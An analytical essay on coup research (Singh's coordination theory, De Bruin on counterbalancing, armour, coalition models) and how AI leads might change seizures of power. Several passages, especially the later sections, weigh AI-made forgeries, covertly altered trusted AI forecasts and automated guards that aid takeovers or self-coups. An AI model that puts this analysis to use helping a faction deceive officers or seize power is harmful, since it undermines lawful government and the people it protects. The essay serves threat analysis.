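One traditional view is that a coup is a small battle. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) associates this view with Edward Luttwak, who stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill in his handbook on coups and assumes that the more competent side will probably win. If Luttwak is right, AI that made a faction faster or better informed should help it fairly directly. Singh objects that both sides in a coup come from the same country and want to govern it, so neither wants a civil war. They are reluctant to shoot, and they usually surrender or run when things go badly.

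Singh also doubts other scholars' comparison of a coup to an election, which goes to the side that wins over more of the undecided. He spent 300 hours talking with participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, as he recounts on Good Authority, a political science site. Most of the officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, and they felt responsible for soldiers who might die for the losing one.

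Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, according to a review on Good Authority. Each officer tries to predict what the others will do, because an officer who guesses wrong may lose a career or a life.

This explains why plotters so often head for the radio station. They can phone one commander to say that the coup is winning, but a broadcast reaches all the commanders and lets each know that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. According to Singh, plotters waste their airtime if they use it to explain why their cause is just. They need to convince listeners that the coup has already won and that almost everyone important has joined, which can become true because people believe it.

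### How a belief can decide a coup

Suppose every commander faces the same payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| | Coup wins | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Back the coup | 1 | −4 |
| Back the government | −2 | 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in a commander's estimate, that the coup succeeds. Backing the coup is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4, on average. Backing the government is worth −2*p*. The commander therefore joins only if

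5*p* − 4 > −2*p*, which means *p* > 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

If such commanders all believe the coup has a 50 per cent chance of success, joining is worth −1.5 and staying loyal −1, so they all stay loyal. If a broadcast raises that shared belief to 60 per cent, joining is worth −1 and staying loyal −1.2, so they all change sides, though no unit has become stronger. The coup wins because they all joined. Had the broadcast failed, they would all have stayed loyal and the coup would have failed, making loyalty the right choice. Each of them would have preferred no coup attempt, which is worth 0, to joining at −1.

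The same arithmetic can include political convictions. A commander who dislikes the plotters might value joining a winning coup at −1, and would then join only if he put its chance of success above 80 per cent. An enthusiast who values it at 3 would join at anything above 44 per cent. When everyone puts the chance at 50 per cent, the enthusiasts have already joined, and the broadcast adds the commanders in the middle. If their defection pushes the estimate past 80 per cent, the opponents join as well. Convictions affect the order in which officers join, but an observer who saw only the end of the coup would find officers of every opinion on the winning side.

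The example takes the starting belief as given. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, derive beliefs from the strength of the regime, which they call θ. In their model a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least θ. If θ is zero or less, the coup wins with nobody's help, and if θ is above 1 it fails even if everyone joins. Each person gets a slightly different impression of θ and joins if the regime looks weak enough. As those impressions become very accurate, the coup succeeds whenever

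θ ≤ *b*/(1 + *b*),

where *b* is the gain from joining a coup that wins, relative to the cost of joining one that fails. In the example, joining a winning coup improves a commander's payoff by 3 (from −2 to 1), and joining a failing one costs 4. That makes *b* equal to 3/4 and the cutoff 3/7, so plotters who need fewer than about 43 per cent of the commanders would win.

The exact cutoff is not very reliable, because the laboratory experiments that Baker and colleagues cite give only limited support to this way of predicting which outcome a group will settle on. But the model helps show what the three views disagree about. People who think a faction needs only enough AI expect machines to push θ down to zero. Rivals with strong AI of their own might push it above 1. Expectations can decide the outcome only when θ is between 0 and 1, so the third view depends on most real cases falling in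 that range.

### Rank, and the Soviet coup that should have worked

Singh tests his theory partly by comparing plotters of different ranks, and he found that the chance of success rises with rank. Plots from the top usually involve generals. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels lead plots from the middle, and plots from the bottom come from captains, more junior officers and enlisted soldiers. If coups were battles, the middle ranks ought to do well, because they command the fighting units.

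Singh's dataset has 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded and 197 came from the middle or bottom of the military hierarchy, according to *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* by Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021). In their own data on 477 coups from 1950 to 2017, elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 per cent. These groups only roughly match Singh's levels, because Albrecht and colleagues sort plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite. They count Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1954 coup in Egypt as an elite one, although he was only a colonel, because he already sat on the ruling junta.

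Singh thinks generals do better at coups because they have the connections and influence to make a coup look finished. Eschenauer-Engler adds that senior officers consult one another regularly and can coordinate through ordinary military channels, so they depend less on public broadcasts. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's book under the same title, *Seizing Power*, suggests that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. He also points out that the statistical case rests on only two correlates, rank and the outcomes of past coups. The objection is fair, but a general's extra power consists largely of units that colonels and majors lead, and he loses it if they refuse to take part.

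The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 is better evidence against the battle theory, because the stronger side lost. All the high-level officers supported the coup, as Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance, had much less force behind him. In Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. The plotters began to doubt their own troops and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, almost certain that the soldiers would not obey. The coup soon collapsed.

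Better AI for planning the attack would not have made the soldiers more willing to carry it out. A good AI adviser might still have helped the plotters by working out that the reports of mass desertion were false. The case also counts against any simple claim that command decides coups, because rank helped the plotters only as long as they and everyone else expected their orders to be obeyed.

### Where expectations come from

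Singh says that coups are "almost entirely internal to the military" and that ideology and public opinion hardly affect their outcome. His critics have good counterexamples, such as the attempt to overthrow Hitler in July 1944. Officers wavered while nobody knew whether Hitler was alive, and even supporters of the plot began to desert once Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that he was. The conspirators kept claiming that the whole army was with them, but Orbach argues that this was no longer credible because both sides believed German soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler.

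In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Most officers regarded his word as final, and the rebels lost their support. Every officer now knew what the others would feel bound to do, even though the emperor had added no troops to the government's side. An order from the right person can therefore work like Singh's broadcast, and it may work better in a country with a strong tradition of obedience.

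A coup with good messaging can also fail because some officers stay loyal to the government. Rabinowitz points to Ghana in 1967, where plotters gained control of the information reaching senior officers and discouraged them from resisting, but loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

Singh discounts civilians on the grounds that most coups are over before civilians can organise. They did have time in Burkina Faso in September 2015, when the presidential guard staged a coup. In *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago cite reporting that protests against the coup showed that the guard did not control most of the country. Four days after the coup began, leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government. The protesters could not have beaten the guard in a fight, but they mattered because the army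 could see them. This fits the coordination theory, though it contradicts Singh's conclusion about civilians.

It is hard to know how far this applies to the countries that lead in AI. Orbach complains that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that countries where bloodless coups are routine need a quite different analysis from countries where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy. In the example, commanders start by thinking that the coup has an even chance of succeeding. In a country that has never had a successful coup, they might start at 5 per cent, and one broadcast would be unlikely to raise that to 57 per cent.

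A president attempting a self-coup starts from a much better position. Officers expect one another to obey the president because they do so every day, so the president's opponents must change that shared expectation. The vote of South Korea's legislators in December 2024 may have helped change it by showing soldiers and officials that even members of the president's party opposed him.

### Why plotters with few guns can have a high success rate

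Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, also models coups as a coordination problem, but among elites whose weight depends on their arms, command and proximity to the ruler. In this model, people with none of these add nothing, so even a large mob of them doesn't amount to a small coup. An officer with few soldiers might still carry a lot of weight by being close to the ruler or by commanding people who control something important.

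Capozza claims that coups succeed most often for the actors with the least firepower. Capozza's explanation is that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so their success rate reflects how good the odds must be before they will act. Plotters who would gain as much from winning as they would lose from failing act at 50 per cent, while those who would lose three times as much wait for 75 per cent. People with little firepower may seldom get odds that good, but researchers see only the occasions when they do. Their high success rate therefore does not mean that having less firepower helps, and it is not strong evidence that weapons, or presumably AI, are overrated.

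Selection also complicates the evidence on rank. Generals may succeed more often because they have comfortable positions to lose and so wait for better odds. Taken literally, Capozza's logic implies that the elite officers in Albrecht and colleagues' data acted as if failure would be about three times as bad as victory would be good, while the combat officers acted as if it would be less than half as bad. The second ratio is odd because the combat officers risked execution. Perhaps they overestimated their chances, or expected a purge that would have ruined them anyway. Capozza's model includes fear of a purge, which gives people a reason to strike first.

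The selection effect would explain why success rates have changed so little. Baker and colleagues, using the Cline Center's data for 1950 to 2021, find a modest recent decline in the frequency of coups and a fairly stable success rate of about 45 per cent. If AI improved every plotter's prospects, plotters might try more often, or with less preparation, and still succeed at about the same rate. The success rate would then stay stable even though AI had a large effect, so the historical rate is weak evidence of how much a given plotter would gain from better AI.

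### Soldiers still hold the equipment

Expectations matter only while people make the decisions, and people still make most of them in today's armed forces. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander, describes how far the US military is from handing its weapons to AI. It has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. People operate its equipment, which is physically secured and mostly disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

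Most military drones still have human pilots and use narrow AI, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Militaries are slow to replace old equipment even when something better is available. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the US nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler is arguing against the idea that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force, and only some of his argument applies to human plotters. It applies best to a company executive who has superb AI and no troops. The executive's hacking tools cannot reach an offline helicopter any more than a rogue AI's could. But a general does not need to hack the helicopter, because its crew already takes the general's orders. Steckler lists persuading or threatening leaders into ordering their forces to stand down as one of the ways AI might try to take over. Human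 plotters have always done this, and it requires no new equipment. Thailand's 2014 coup used no tanks, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*

Slow adoption therefore weakens the other two views for now. A leader cannot yet replace the crews with loyal machines, and an outsider with a lead in AI cannot take the machines from the crews, so both still need people to choose their side. The delay may be shorter for a plotter who needs only a small automated force, since a president might automate one guard unit long before the army replaced its helicopters.

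### How AI could change what officers expect

An officer can fly a helicopter with no AI in it and still rely on AI to find out what is happening in the capital, so AI could affect a coup without being used to fire weapons.

Controlling one broadcaster is no longer enough to win a coup. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, CNN Turk and a major newspaper. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the soldiers' tanks and the coup failed. Orbach expects future winners to spread their own account skilfully while making the other side's news look fake. AI could help with both, since it can produce large amounts of false evidence and adapt it to each recipient.

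If fakes are easy to make, people might also become harder to persuade. In the example, a broadcast raises the shared belief from 50 to 60 per cent only if commanders think a winning coup is 1.5 times as likely to produce it as a losing one. If a losing faction could fabricate the same broadcast as easily, that ratio would fall to 1 and the broadcast would not change commanders' beliefs. Commanders who start at 5 per cent would need evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a winning coup as from a losing one to reach the threshold of 57 per cent.

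If officers stopped believing what they saw on screens, they would probably rely more on secure military channels and on people they knew. That would help senior officers and whoever already held office, so command would matter more. A lead in AI could still help a faction if its forgeries got past the other side's detection tools, or if its own tools exposed the other side's lies in time. Relative capability therefore still matters under the third view. If both factions use AI to influence the same officers, the one with the better system may win even though neither side's weapons have changed.

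An AI system that many officers consulted would have more influence than any single forgery. Suppose all the commanders in the example ask the same trusted system whether the coup will succeed, and each knows that the others are asking. If it answers 60 per cent, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if it answers 50 per cent, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. Even an honest system could not give a neutral forecast, because its answer would help cause the result. A faction that could secretly alter the answers might need only to control the system the commanders trusted, even if that system was no more capable than those of its rivals.

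A faction's lead in AI might also change expectations about who will win, simply because people know about it. But officers can't judge how good a secret AI model is as easily as they can count tanks. A faction that hides its lead gets no support from people who want to join the stronger side, but demonstrating the lead warns its rivals.

Very capable AI could even make allies harder to recruit. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because people won't join a junta they fear too much. Officers might feel the same about a faction that could replace them with machines after it won. Suppose the officers in the example expect a payoff of −2 under the new regime whether or not they helped it. Joining is then worth 2*p* − 4, which is worse than the −2*p* they get from not joining at any chance of success below 100 per cent. The faction would have to manage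 without them or make a promise they believed.

Automated units would change the calculation for human commanders, because a machine's behaviour need not depend on who is winning. Suppose a coup needs 70 per cent of all units, and 40 per cent are automated and will refuse illegal orders whatever happens. The plotters can then get at most 60 per cent, so human commanders who know this have no reason to join. If the same machines openly obeyed the plotters, only half of the human-led units would have to follow.

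## Would rival armed services resist? Evidence from counterbalancing

Many rulers can't be sure which side their soldiers would take, so they keep a second armed force whose commanders have their own reasons to resist a coup by the first. The more often such forces resist, the less a faction can rely on AI that is only good enough.

### Guards close to the palace

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still in office when Quinlivan wrote. All three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or to members of trusted tribes and sects. They also paid for a parallel military and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. They trained regular officers to a high technical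 standard, in part because officers who understand war also understand how risky a coup is.

A parallel military must be big, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal units near the places that a coup must capture, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war against the regular army. In the late 1990s Syria had nine regular armoured and mechanised divisions, while its Republican Guard and special forces had one division each. Saudi Arabia stationed its army in military cities on the edges of the country and put National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. Quinlivan adds that a parallel force needs heavy weapons like the army's and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry, and that it must believe it can face regular units.

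If Quinlivan is right about guards, how much extra AI a faction needs when rivals oppose it (*r* in the earlier example) depends on what forces those rivals can get to a few buildings in the first hours. A modest guard force next to the palace might therefore raise *r* much more than an agency with excellent AI but no units near the capital.

Numbers alone didn't make a force useful. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, may have reached 650,000 people during the war with Iran, but it was poorly trained, had few supporting weapons, and often collapsed when Iranian troops attacked. The Republican Guard began that war as little more than one brigade. The regime sent it to help capture the Iranian city of Khorramshahr in 1980, but ordered one of its units back to Baghdad to protect the leadership.

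Loyal people are also scarce. Quinlivan calculates that a community must number more than 70,000 to supply 10,000 soldiers aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam Hussein's own tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population, so a ruler who trusted only relatives could never staff a large army. It is fairly safe to infer that automated units would remove this limit, since a ruler doesn't need family ties to control drones.

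### Fewer successes, but no fewer attempts

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, which makes it hard to tell whether their parallel forces saved them. De Bruin makes the same criticism of many earlier studies in *6+1 Questions* (2021). For her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. The data cover who supervised each force, who staffed it, how it was equipped and where it was deployed, so she could identify the forces that might stop an army.

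De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. But these rulers don't face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

An earlier article of hers, available as Strategic Study India's *Coup-Proofing for Dummies* (2014), suggests how large the effect is. Around 40 per cent of coups succeeded on average, compared with 21 per cent in countries with three or more overlapping security forces and 14 per cent where ethnic or party loyalties tied the extra forces to the ruler. The average includes countries with several forces, so the gap between them and other countries must be wider than these figures show. But the percentages appear not to be adjusted for the many other differences between the two groups.

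A ruler's risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If attempts succeed 21 per cent of the time instead of 40, the ruler is safer unless attempts become about 1.9 times as frequent. Counterbalancing can therefore be worthwhile even if it provokes some coup attempts. This may explain why nearly 80 per cent of leaders in the developing world used some kind of paramilitary counterweight, as De Bruin found.

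The kind of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin found that the risk of a coup attempt rises in the year after a ruler creates a popular militia or an intelligence service, but found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. The governments of Sierra Leone and Cuba survived after building up paramilitary police, and Mali's fell after creating a militia, but soldiers overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966 even though he had created a presidential guard.

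De Bruin's results fit poorly with Capozza's argument that plotters wait until the odds justify the risk. If plotters could see that a guard would fight, they should attempt fewer coups and win about as often when they did try. Instead they try as often and lose more. Plotters may be unable to find out who will resist because they have to plan in secret. Or they may know the odds are poor but expect the new force to take their money and recruits, and so act before it grows stronger. The extra attempts in the first year fit the second explanation quite well.

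### What a guard's officers stand to lose

Separate chains of command make a conspiracy harder to organise. Generals in a single army can meet without arousing suspicion, but the commanders of an army and a presidential guard seldom meet. Plotters may therefore have to announce the coup first and hope that the guard goes along with it. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see whether this difficulty in coordinating explained the failures. It played some part, but the guards' own reasons for resisting mattered much more.

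Those reasons come from a commitment problem, in which a side gaining power can't credibly promise not to use it later. A guard that served the old ruler is dangerous to the new rulers because the old ruler might use it to fight back, so they have good reason to disband it. They can promise the guard's officers that their jobs are safe, but the officers know that nothing will hold the new rulers to that promise once they are in office.

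A small calculation shows how this interest interacts with military strength. Suppose a guard commander can either fight or stand aside. Let *L* be what the commander loses if the coup wins, *d* the amount by which fighting lowers the coup's chance of success, and *c* the cost of fighting. The commander fights if

*L* × *d* > *c*.

With *L* at 2 and *c* at 0.5, the guard must be able to cut the coup's chance of success by more than 25 percentage points before it is worth fighting. If the commander expects prison and puts *L* at 10, a cut of just over 5 points is enough. A commander who has nothing to lose won't fight at all. (The formula leaves out duty and conviction, and it assumes that a losing guard is no worse off for having fought, apart from *c*.)

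De Bruin's finding is mainly about *L*, but better AI would probably affect *d*. A guard with good AI might notice a coup earlier or respond faster, making resistance more worthwhile. A plotter with a very large lead might push *d* so close to zero that even officers who expected prison would stand aside, but a small lead would be unlikely to do that. So rivals with weaker AI could still resist if they had enough to lose.

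In Venezuela in 2002, Hugo Chávez's presidential guard drove the leaders of a coup out of the palace, and the coup failed. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin found only weak correlations between the overall strength of a country's military and whether coups there succeeded. The correlation across countries could be weak even if strength matters within each one, because a stronger army gives both plotters and loyalists more to fight with.

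Presidential guards also stage coups, as Niger's did in 2023 and Burkina Faso's in 2015, so a president can't assume a force will be loyal just because it has a separate commander. These cases don't contradict the argument about motives, since a guard that leads a coup doesn't have to fear the new rulers.

### Sudan, where the counterweight went to war

An armed counterweight also makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, according to De Bruin, although most attempts don't. She compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its coup of 1965, which became a civil war.

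The war that began in Sudan on 15 April 2023 is a more recent example of what can happen when a country has two armies. The long-time dictator Omar al-Bashir saw the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo ("Hemedti"), as protection against a coup by the regular army. Writing in the war's second week, the political scientist Brandon Bolte traces how the RSF became strong enough to fight that army.

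After rebels seized an air force base in 2003, Bashir's government was too weak to defeat them alone and came to depend on Arab militias known as the Janjaweed. When a 2006 peace agreement called for the militias to disarm, many revolted, including Hemedti's. The government eventually weakened Hemedti enough to make him negotiate, then won him back with weapons, money and official status for his force. Bashir later ended the intelligence service's command over the RSF, which freed the RSF from most of the state's control.

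The RSF joined the army in overthrowing Bashir in 2019, although one would have expected it to defend him based on De Bruin's averages. The Middle East Policy Council's *Spoils of the War Economy Drive Sudan’s Bloody Civil Conflict* says that the RSF protected people protesting against his rule and then shared power in a coalition of soldiers and civilians. In October 2021 the army and the RSF acted together again, arresting the prime minister and suspending civilian-led government.

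They fell out over a plan to merge the RSF into the army's command structure. Bolte argues that Hemedti had strong reason to resist the merger, which would have ended his autonomy and influence. The RSF attacked in Khartoum, and *The Fall of Khartoum* (Etefa 2026) describes how swiftly it overran the capital. More than 400 people died in the first eleven days. According to the Small Arms Survey, the RSF had help from the United Arab Emirates, the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar's forces and the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company.

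In *How the Rise of the Rapid Support Forces Sparked Sudan’s Meteoric Descent*, D'Agoôt, a former deputy chief of Sudanese intelligence, also blames the strains of the transition from dictatorship. A more settled government might well have managed the two generals, but the RSF's interest in its own weapons and power explains most of what it did. Removing Bashir let it keep its weapons and gain a share of the government, and the merger would have taken both away. To predict whether an armed service will resist a takeover, it probably helps more to know what its commanders expect to happen to them than whom they are supposed to protect.

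If the same holds for AI, plans to combine several agencies' AI systems could be dangerous in themselves. An intelligence chief who had to hand over the agency's systems to a single national command would be in a position like Hemedti's. But most intelligence chiefs don't have a private army, or gold and looting to pay for one, and in a country with strong courts they would more likely complain to the legislature.

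### Strong guardians and heavy equipment

Bashir's fall is an example of what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Rulers can reduce the danger by dividing or weakening their forces, but then those forces fight badly.

Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister until 2014, moved key brigades out of the military chain of command, replaced experienced commanders with loyalists and took direct control of the interior ministry's forces. In northern Iraq, the army, the border guard and the federal police shared responsibility for security, and their soldiers sometimes could not identify one another. The Islamic State captured much of the region in June 2014. De Bruin argues that Maliki's choices were rational, because a leader ousted in a coup may be exiled or killed, which doesn't usually happen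 after a lost battle.

*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that coup attempts were less likely in countries with more tanks and other armoured vehicles per soldier, whereas the dilemma seems to imply that better equipment makes coups more likely. The study compared the number of these vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers in each country from 1979 to 2019 with Powell and Thyne's record of coup attempts. Of 6,153 country-years, 155 had at least one attempt. The estimated yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.5 per cent with no armoured vehicles to 1.8 per cent at the 75th percentile of vehicles per soldier.

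Choulis and colleagues think that tanks deter plotters by making a failed coup much bloodier. In Afghanistan in 1990, a rebel general's tank brigade fought the armoured units of a paramilitary police force in the capital. Tanks are also conspicuous and usually have to drive in from outside the city. During the Turkish coup attempt of 2016, civilians blocked the gates of bases so that many tanks couldn't get out. Another explanation is that tanks keep officers happy. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to "give them toys". Choulis and colleagues find this explanation unconvincing because such equipment also makes the army more capable of a coup, and because the result holds when they take military spending into account.

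In the last section's example, a commander joined a coup if its chance of success was above 57 per cent. If the loss from joining a failed coup doubles from 4 to 8, the threshold rises to 8/11, or about 73 per cent. Fewer officers would then join, and plotters who knew this would attempt fewer coups.

Choulis and colleagues found that armour had no effect on whether coups succeeded, although one would expect the remaining attempts to succeed more often because plotters would have waited for better odds. They suggest that armour also leads to standoffs in which the plotters may give up, so the two effects might cancel out.

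The finding holds up in many statistical checks, including one that allows coup risk to affect how many tanks a country buys, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. Knowing a country's level of mechanisation barely helps to forecast coups. Including it raised the average forecasting score from 0.817 to 0.822, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and in three of ten runs the forecasts were better without it.

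In these two sets of results, armour is associated with fewer coup attempts but no change in their success, while counterweights are associated with less success but no fewer attempts. A plausible reason is that plotters can assess armour before they act. Choulis and colleagues note that senior officers usually know how many armoured vehicles each unit has. Nobody can count in advance how many guards will fight, so plotters may find out only after they have started.

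### Rulers choose when to counterbalance

Rulers don't create guards at random, which limits what any of these comparisons can prove. A president who hears rumours of a plot may set up a guard and then face a coup that was coming anyway. De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out this explanation for the rise in coup attempts after a new force appears, in which case the new force didn't provoke them.

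The opposite bias is also possible. If rulers tend to create guards when the army is already weak, later coups might fail because of that weakness, and we would overestimate the guards' effect. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces when the army might retaliate, and how a failed coup affects their ability to do so. It builds on research suggesting that the timing of coup-proofing is essential to its success. A ruler who has just survived a coup may have an unusually good opportunity to divide the forces. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, for instance, Erdoğan purged members of the military and arrested political opponents.

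In *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects*, Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster used data from 1976 to 2005 and found that rulers also learn from counterbalancing in countries with a similar history of coups. This makes it even harder to separate the effects of counterbalancing from the effects of that history.

*Coup-proofing*, a later article on measuring the concept, describes findings that differ from De Bruin's. Powell found in 2012 that the number of ground combat organisations had no significant relationship with coup attempts or their outcomes, but that paramilitary forces reduced both the number of attempts and their success. Tobias Böhmelt and Ulrich Pilster found that coup attempts become less likely as a country approaches two equally strong military organisations, and may become more likely again beyond that point. So we can't assume that every additional armed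 rival makes a country safer.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from counting different things. The economist Jerg Gutmann, who praised De Bruin's data in a short review, wanted to see how her results on coup success would change with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

Holger Albrecht makes a broader criticism in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups in the region became rarer, as Quinlivan also observed, but Albrecht found that an incumbent's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant over a long time in office. In his account, sophisticated coup-proofing ends the cycle of one coup quickly following another and gives the ruler more time, without removing the danger.

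A long reign is weaker evidence of safety from coups than it seems. If every ruler had a 2 per cent chance of falling to a coup each year, 55 per cent would still avoid one for thirty years. Someone who looked only at those survivors might conclude that they had made themselves coup-proof. Albrecht's result doesn't refute De Bruin's, however, because a guard that made coups half as likely to succeed throughout a reign would halve the yearly risk and still leave it constant.

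The best defense against a coup also depends on who attempts it. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different motives and opportunities, so no single strategy is best against both. An AI company's executives would differ from both groups, since they have no soldiers to coordinate and no barracks for a guard to watch.

De Bruin's book is about traditional military coups and doesn't cover self-coups. She says it deals with countries whose norms against coups are weaker than those of the United States. The omission of self-coups matters because a guard that answers to the president works against the army only if the army opposes the president. In a self-coup, the same guard could arrest legislators. The evidence from counterbalancing therefore gives no reason to expect a president's own guard to resist a self-coup.

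### Who resists when machines do the fighting

None of these cases involves AI, and they are hard to apply to it mainly because De Bruin's explanation depends on people fearing for their futures. A presidential guard's officers may fight because they expect the new rulers to dismiss or imprison them, but the software that flies the guard's drones has no such motive unless somebody builds one into it. Resistance would have to come from the people who command the AI systems or from the rules those systems follow.

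If people still command them, the formula for the guard commander still applies, but automation would change each term. Fighting with drones would probably put fewer soldiers at risk, so an officer would have less reason to worry, as Singh's Ghanaian officers did, about soldiers dying on the losing side. The guard might then resist more readily. But plotters with drones would also have less to fear from a failed coup, so the deterrent effect that Choulis and colleagues attribute to tanks might not apply.

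Automation would also leave fewer people with something to lose. A guard of 10,000 soldiers has hundreds of officers, and plotters can't arrest them all at once or pay each of them enough to accept the risk of dismissal. If five people controlled an automated guard of the same strength, plotters could try to arrest or bribe all five. They might get around the commitment problem by paying in advance, since commanders with money already abroad wouldn't have to rely on a promise. A plotter with merely adequate AI might therefore find a rival service run by a handful of commanders easier to neutralise than one with hundreds of officers.

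Building the guard might itself provoke a coup. Soldiers had little reason to see tanks as replacements, because tanks need crews, but automated units could take soldiers' jobs and leave the army unable to remove a ruler. Officers who expected this might attempt a coup, much as De Bruin thinks some do when a ruler creates a new force. They would probably have to act before the new units could fight. A small, secret programme might avoid that reaction, but it would also be a very good way for a president to prepare a self-coup.

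If rules were built into a guard's AI systems, resistance wouldn't depend on anyone's career or on who seemed to be winning. The systems might defend the legislature against any force that tried to close it, including the president's. If the rule was public and soldiers believed it worked, it might deter coups as tanks seem to, because plotters could take it into account beforehand. Superior AI that an agency kept secret, like a guard's hidden loyalty, might defeat a coup without deterring anyone from attempting it.

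Automatic resistance could also start a war automatically. Human commanders often hesitate during a coup, which gives both sides time to back down. Two automated forces with opposing rules, or with different information about who the lawful president was, might start fighting before anyone could stop them. A cautious government might therefore prefer that its automated forces do nothing by default, an option Davidson discusses, but that would give a small faction with adequate AI the time it needed.

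## Would weaker factions combine against the strongest?

A faction that could defeat any single rival may still lose to several at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model how this happens in nondemocracies, where no court or constitution protects the losers. Their model specifies exactly how strong a faction must be to keep the others from removing it.

### Factions with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10

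In the model, every faction knows every other faction's strength. A coalition with more than half of the remaining factions' total strength can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors share power in proportion to their strength, so each prefers weak partners. Because no faction can make a binding promise, the survivors of one round may start another. A faction therefore joins a coalition only if it expects to survive all later rounds.

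If four factions have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, a coalition needs more than 11 of the total 22. The strongest faction falls just short alone. It could reach 13 by allying with the weakest, but it would then be strong enough to remove its ally, 10 to 3. The weakest faction foresees this and refuses, and the other two refuse for the same reason. Recruiting two allies together doesn't help, because the strongest faction would still have more than half of the coalition's strength (17, 18 or 19) and could remove them both.

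The three weaker factions have a combined strength of 12, which is enough to remove the strongest. They then hold together, even though any two of them would have more than half of the remaining 12 and could remove the third. Once a pair had done that, its stronger member would remove the weaker one, so the weaker member of each possible pair refuses to form it.

If the strongest faction has 13 instead of 10, it holds a majority of the total of 25 and can remove all the others by itself. At exactly 12, it only equals the others combined, so neither side has a majority and everyone survives. At 10, it would be removed even though it is twice as strong as its nearest rival, because its safety depends on its strength relative to the whole coalition that would form against it.

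Other changes in strength have stranger effects:

| Strengths | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8, 10 |
| 6, 6, 6, 10 | all four |
| 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3, 4, 4.5 |

When the second faction grows from 5 to 8, it outweighs the two smallest together. They can no longer trust it after a joint victory, so they don't join it, and the strongest faction survives. A rival's rapid progress in AI could therefore make the leading faction safer, because the rival would become too dangerous an ally for the weaker factions.

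In the case raised near the start, three services at level 6 face a faction at level 10 and are deadlocked. Together they are strong enough to win, but any two could afterwards remove the third, and neither of those two could then remove the other, so each service risks being the one removed. If their strengths were 5, 6 and 7, this problem would not arise and the three would remove the strongest faction. No intelligence chief could measure AI strength precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so the model is more useful for identifying what factions should worry about than for predicting who will win.

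The last row shows that a faction can gain by becoming weaker. With a strength of 10, it would lose everything to the other three, but with 4.5 it belongs to the ruling coalition and the faction with 5 is excluded. A leading AI faction could in principle make itself safer by giving up some of its systems. But it would have to convince the others that it had kept no copies, which is much harder than showing that it has disbanded a tank brigade.

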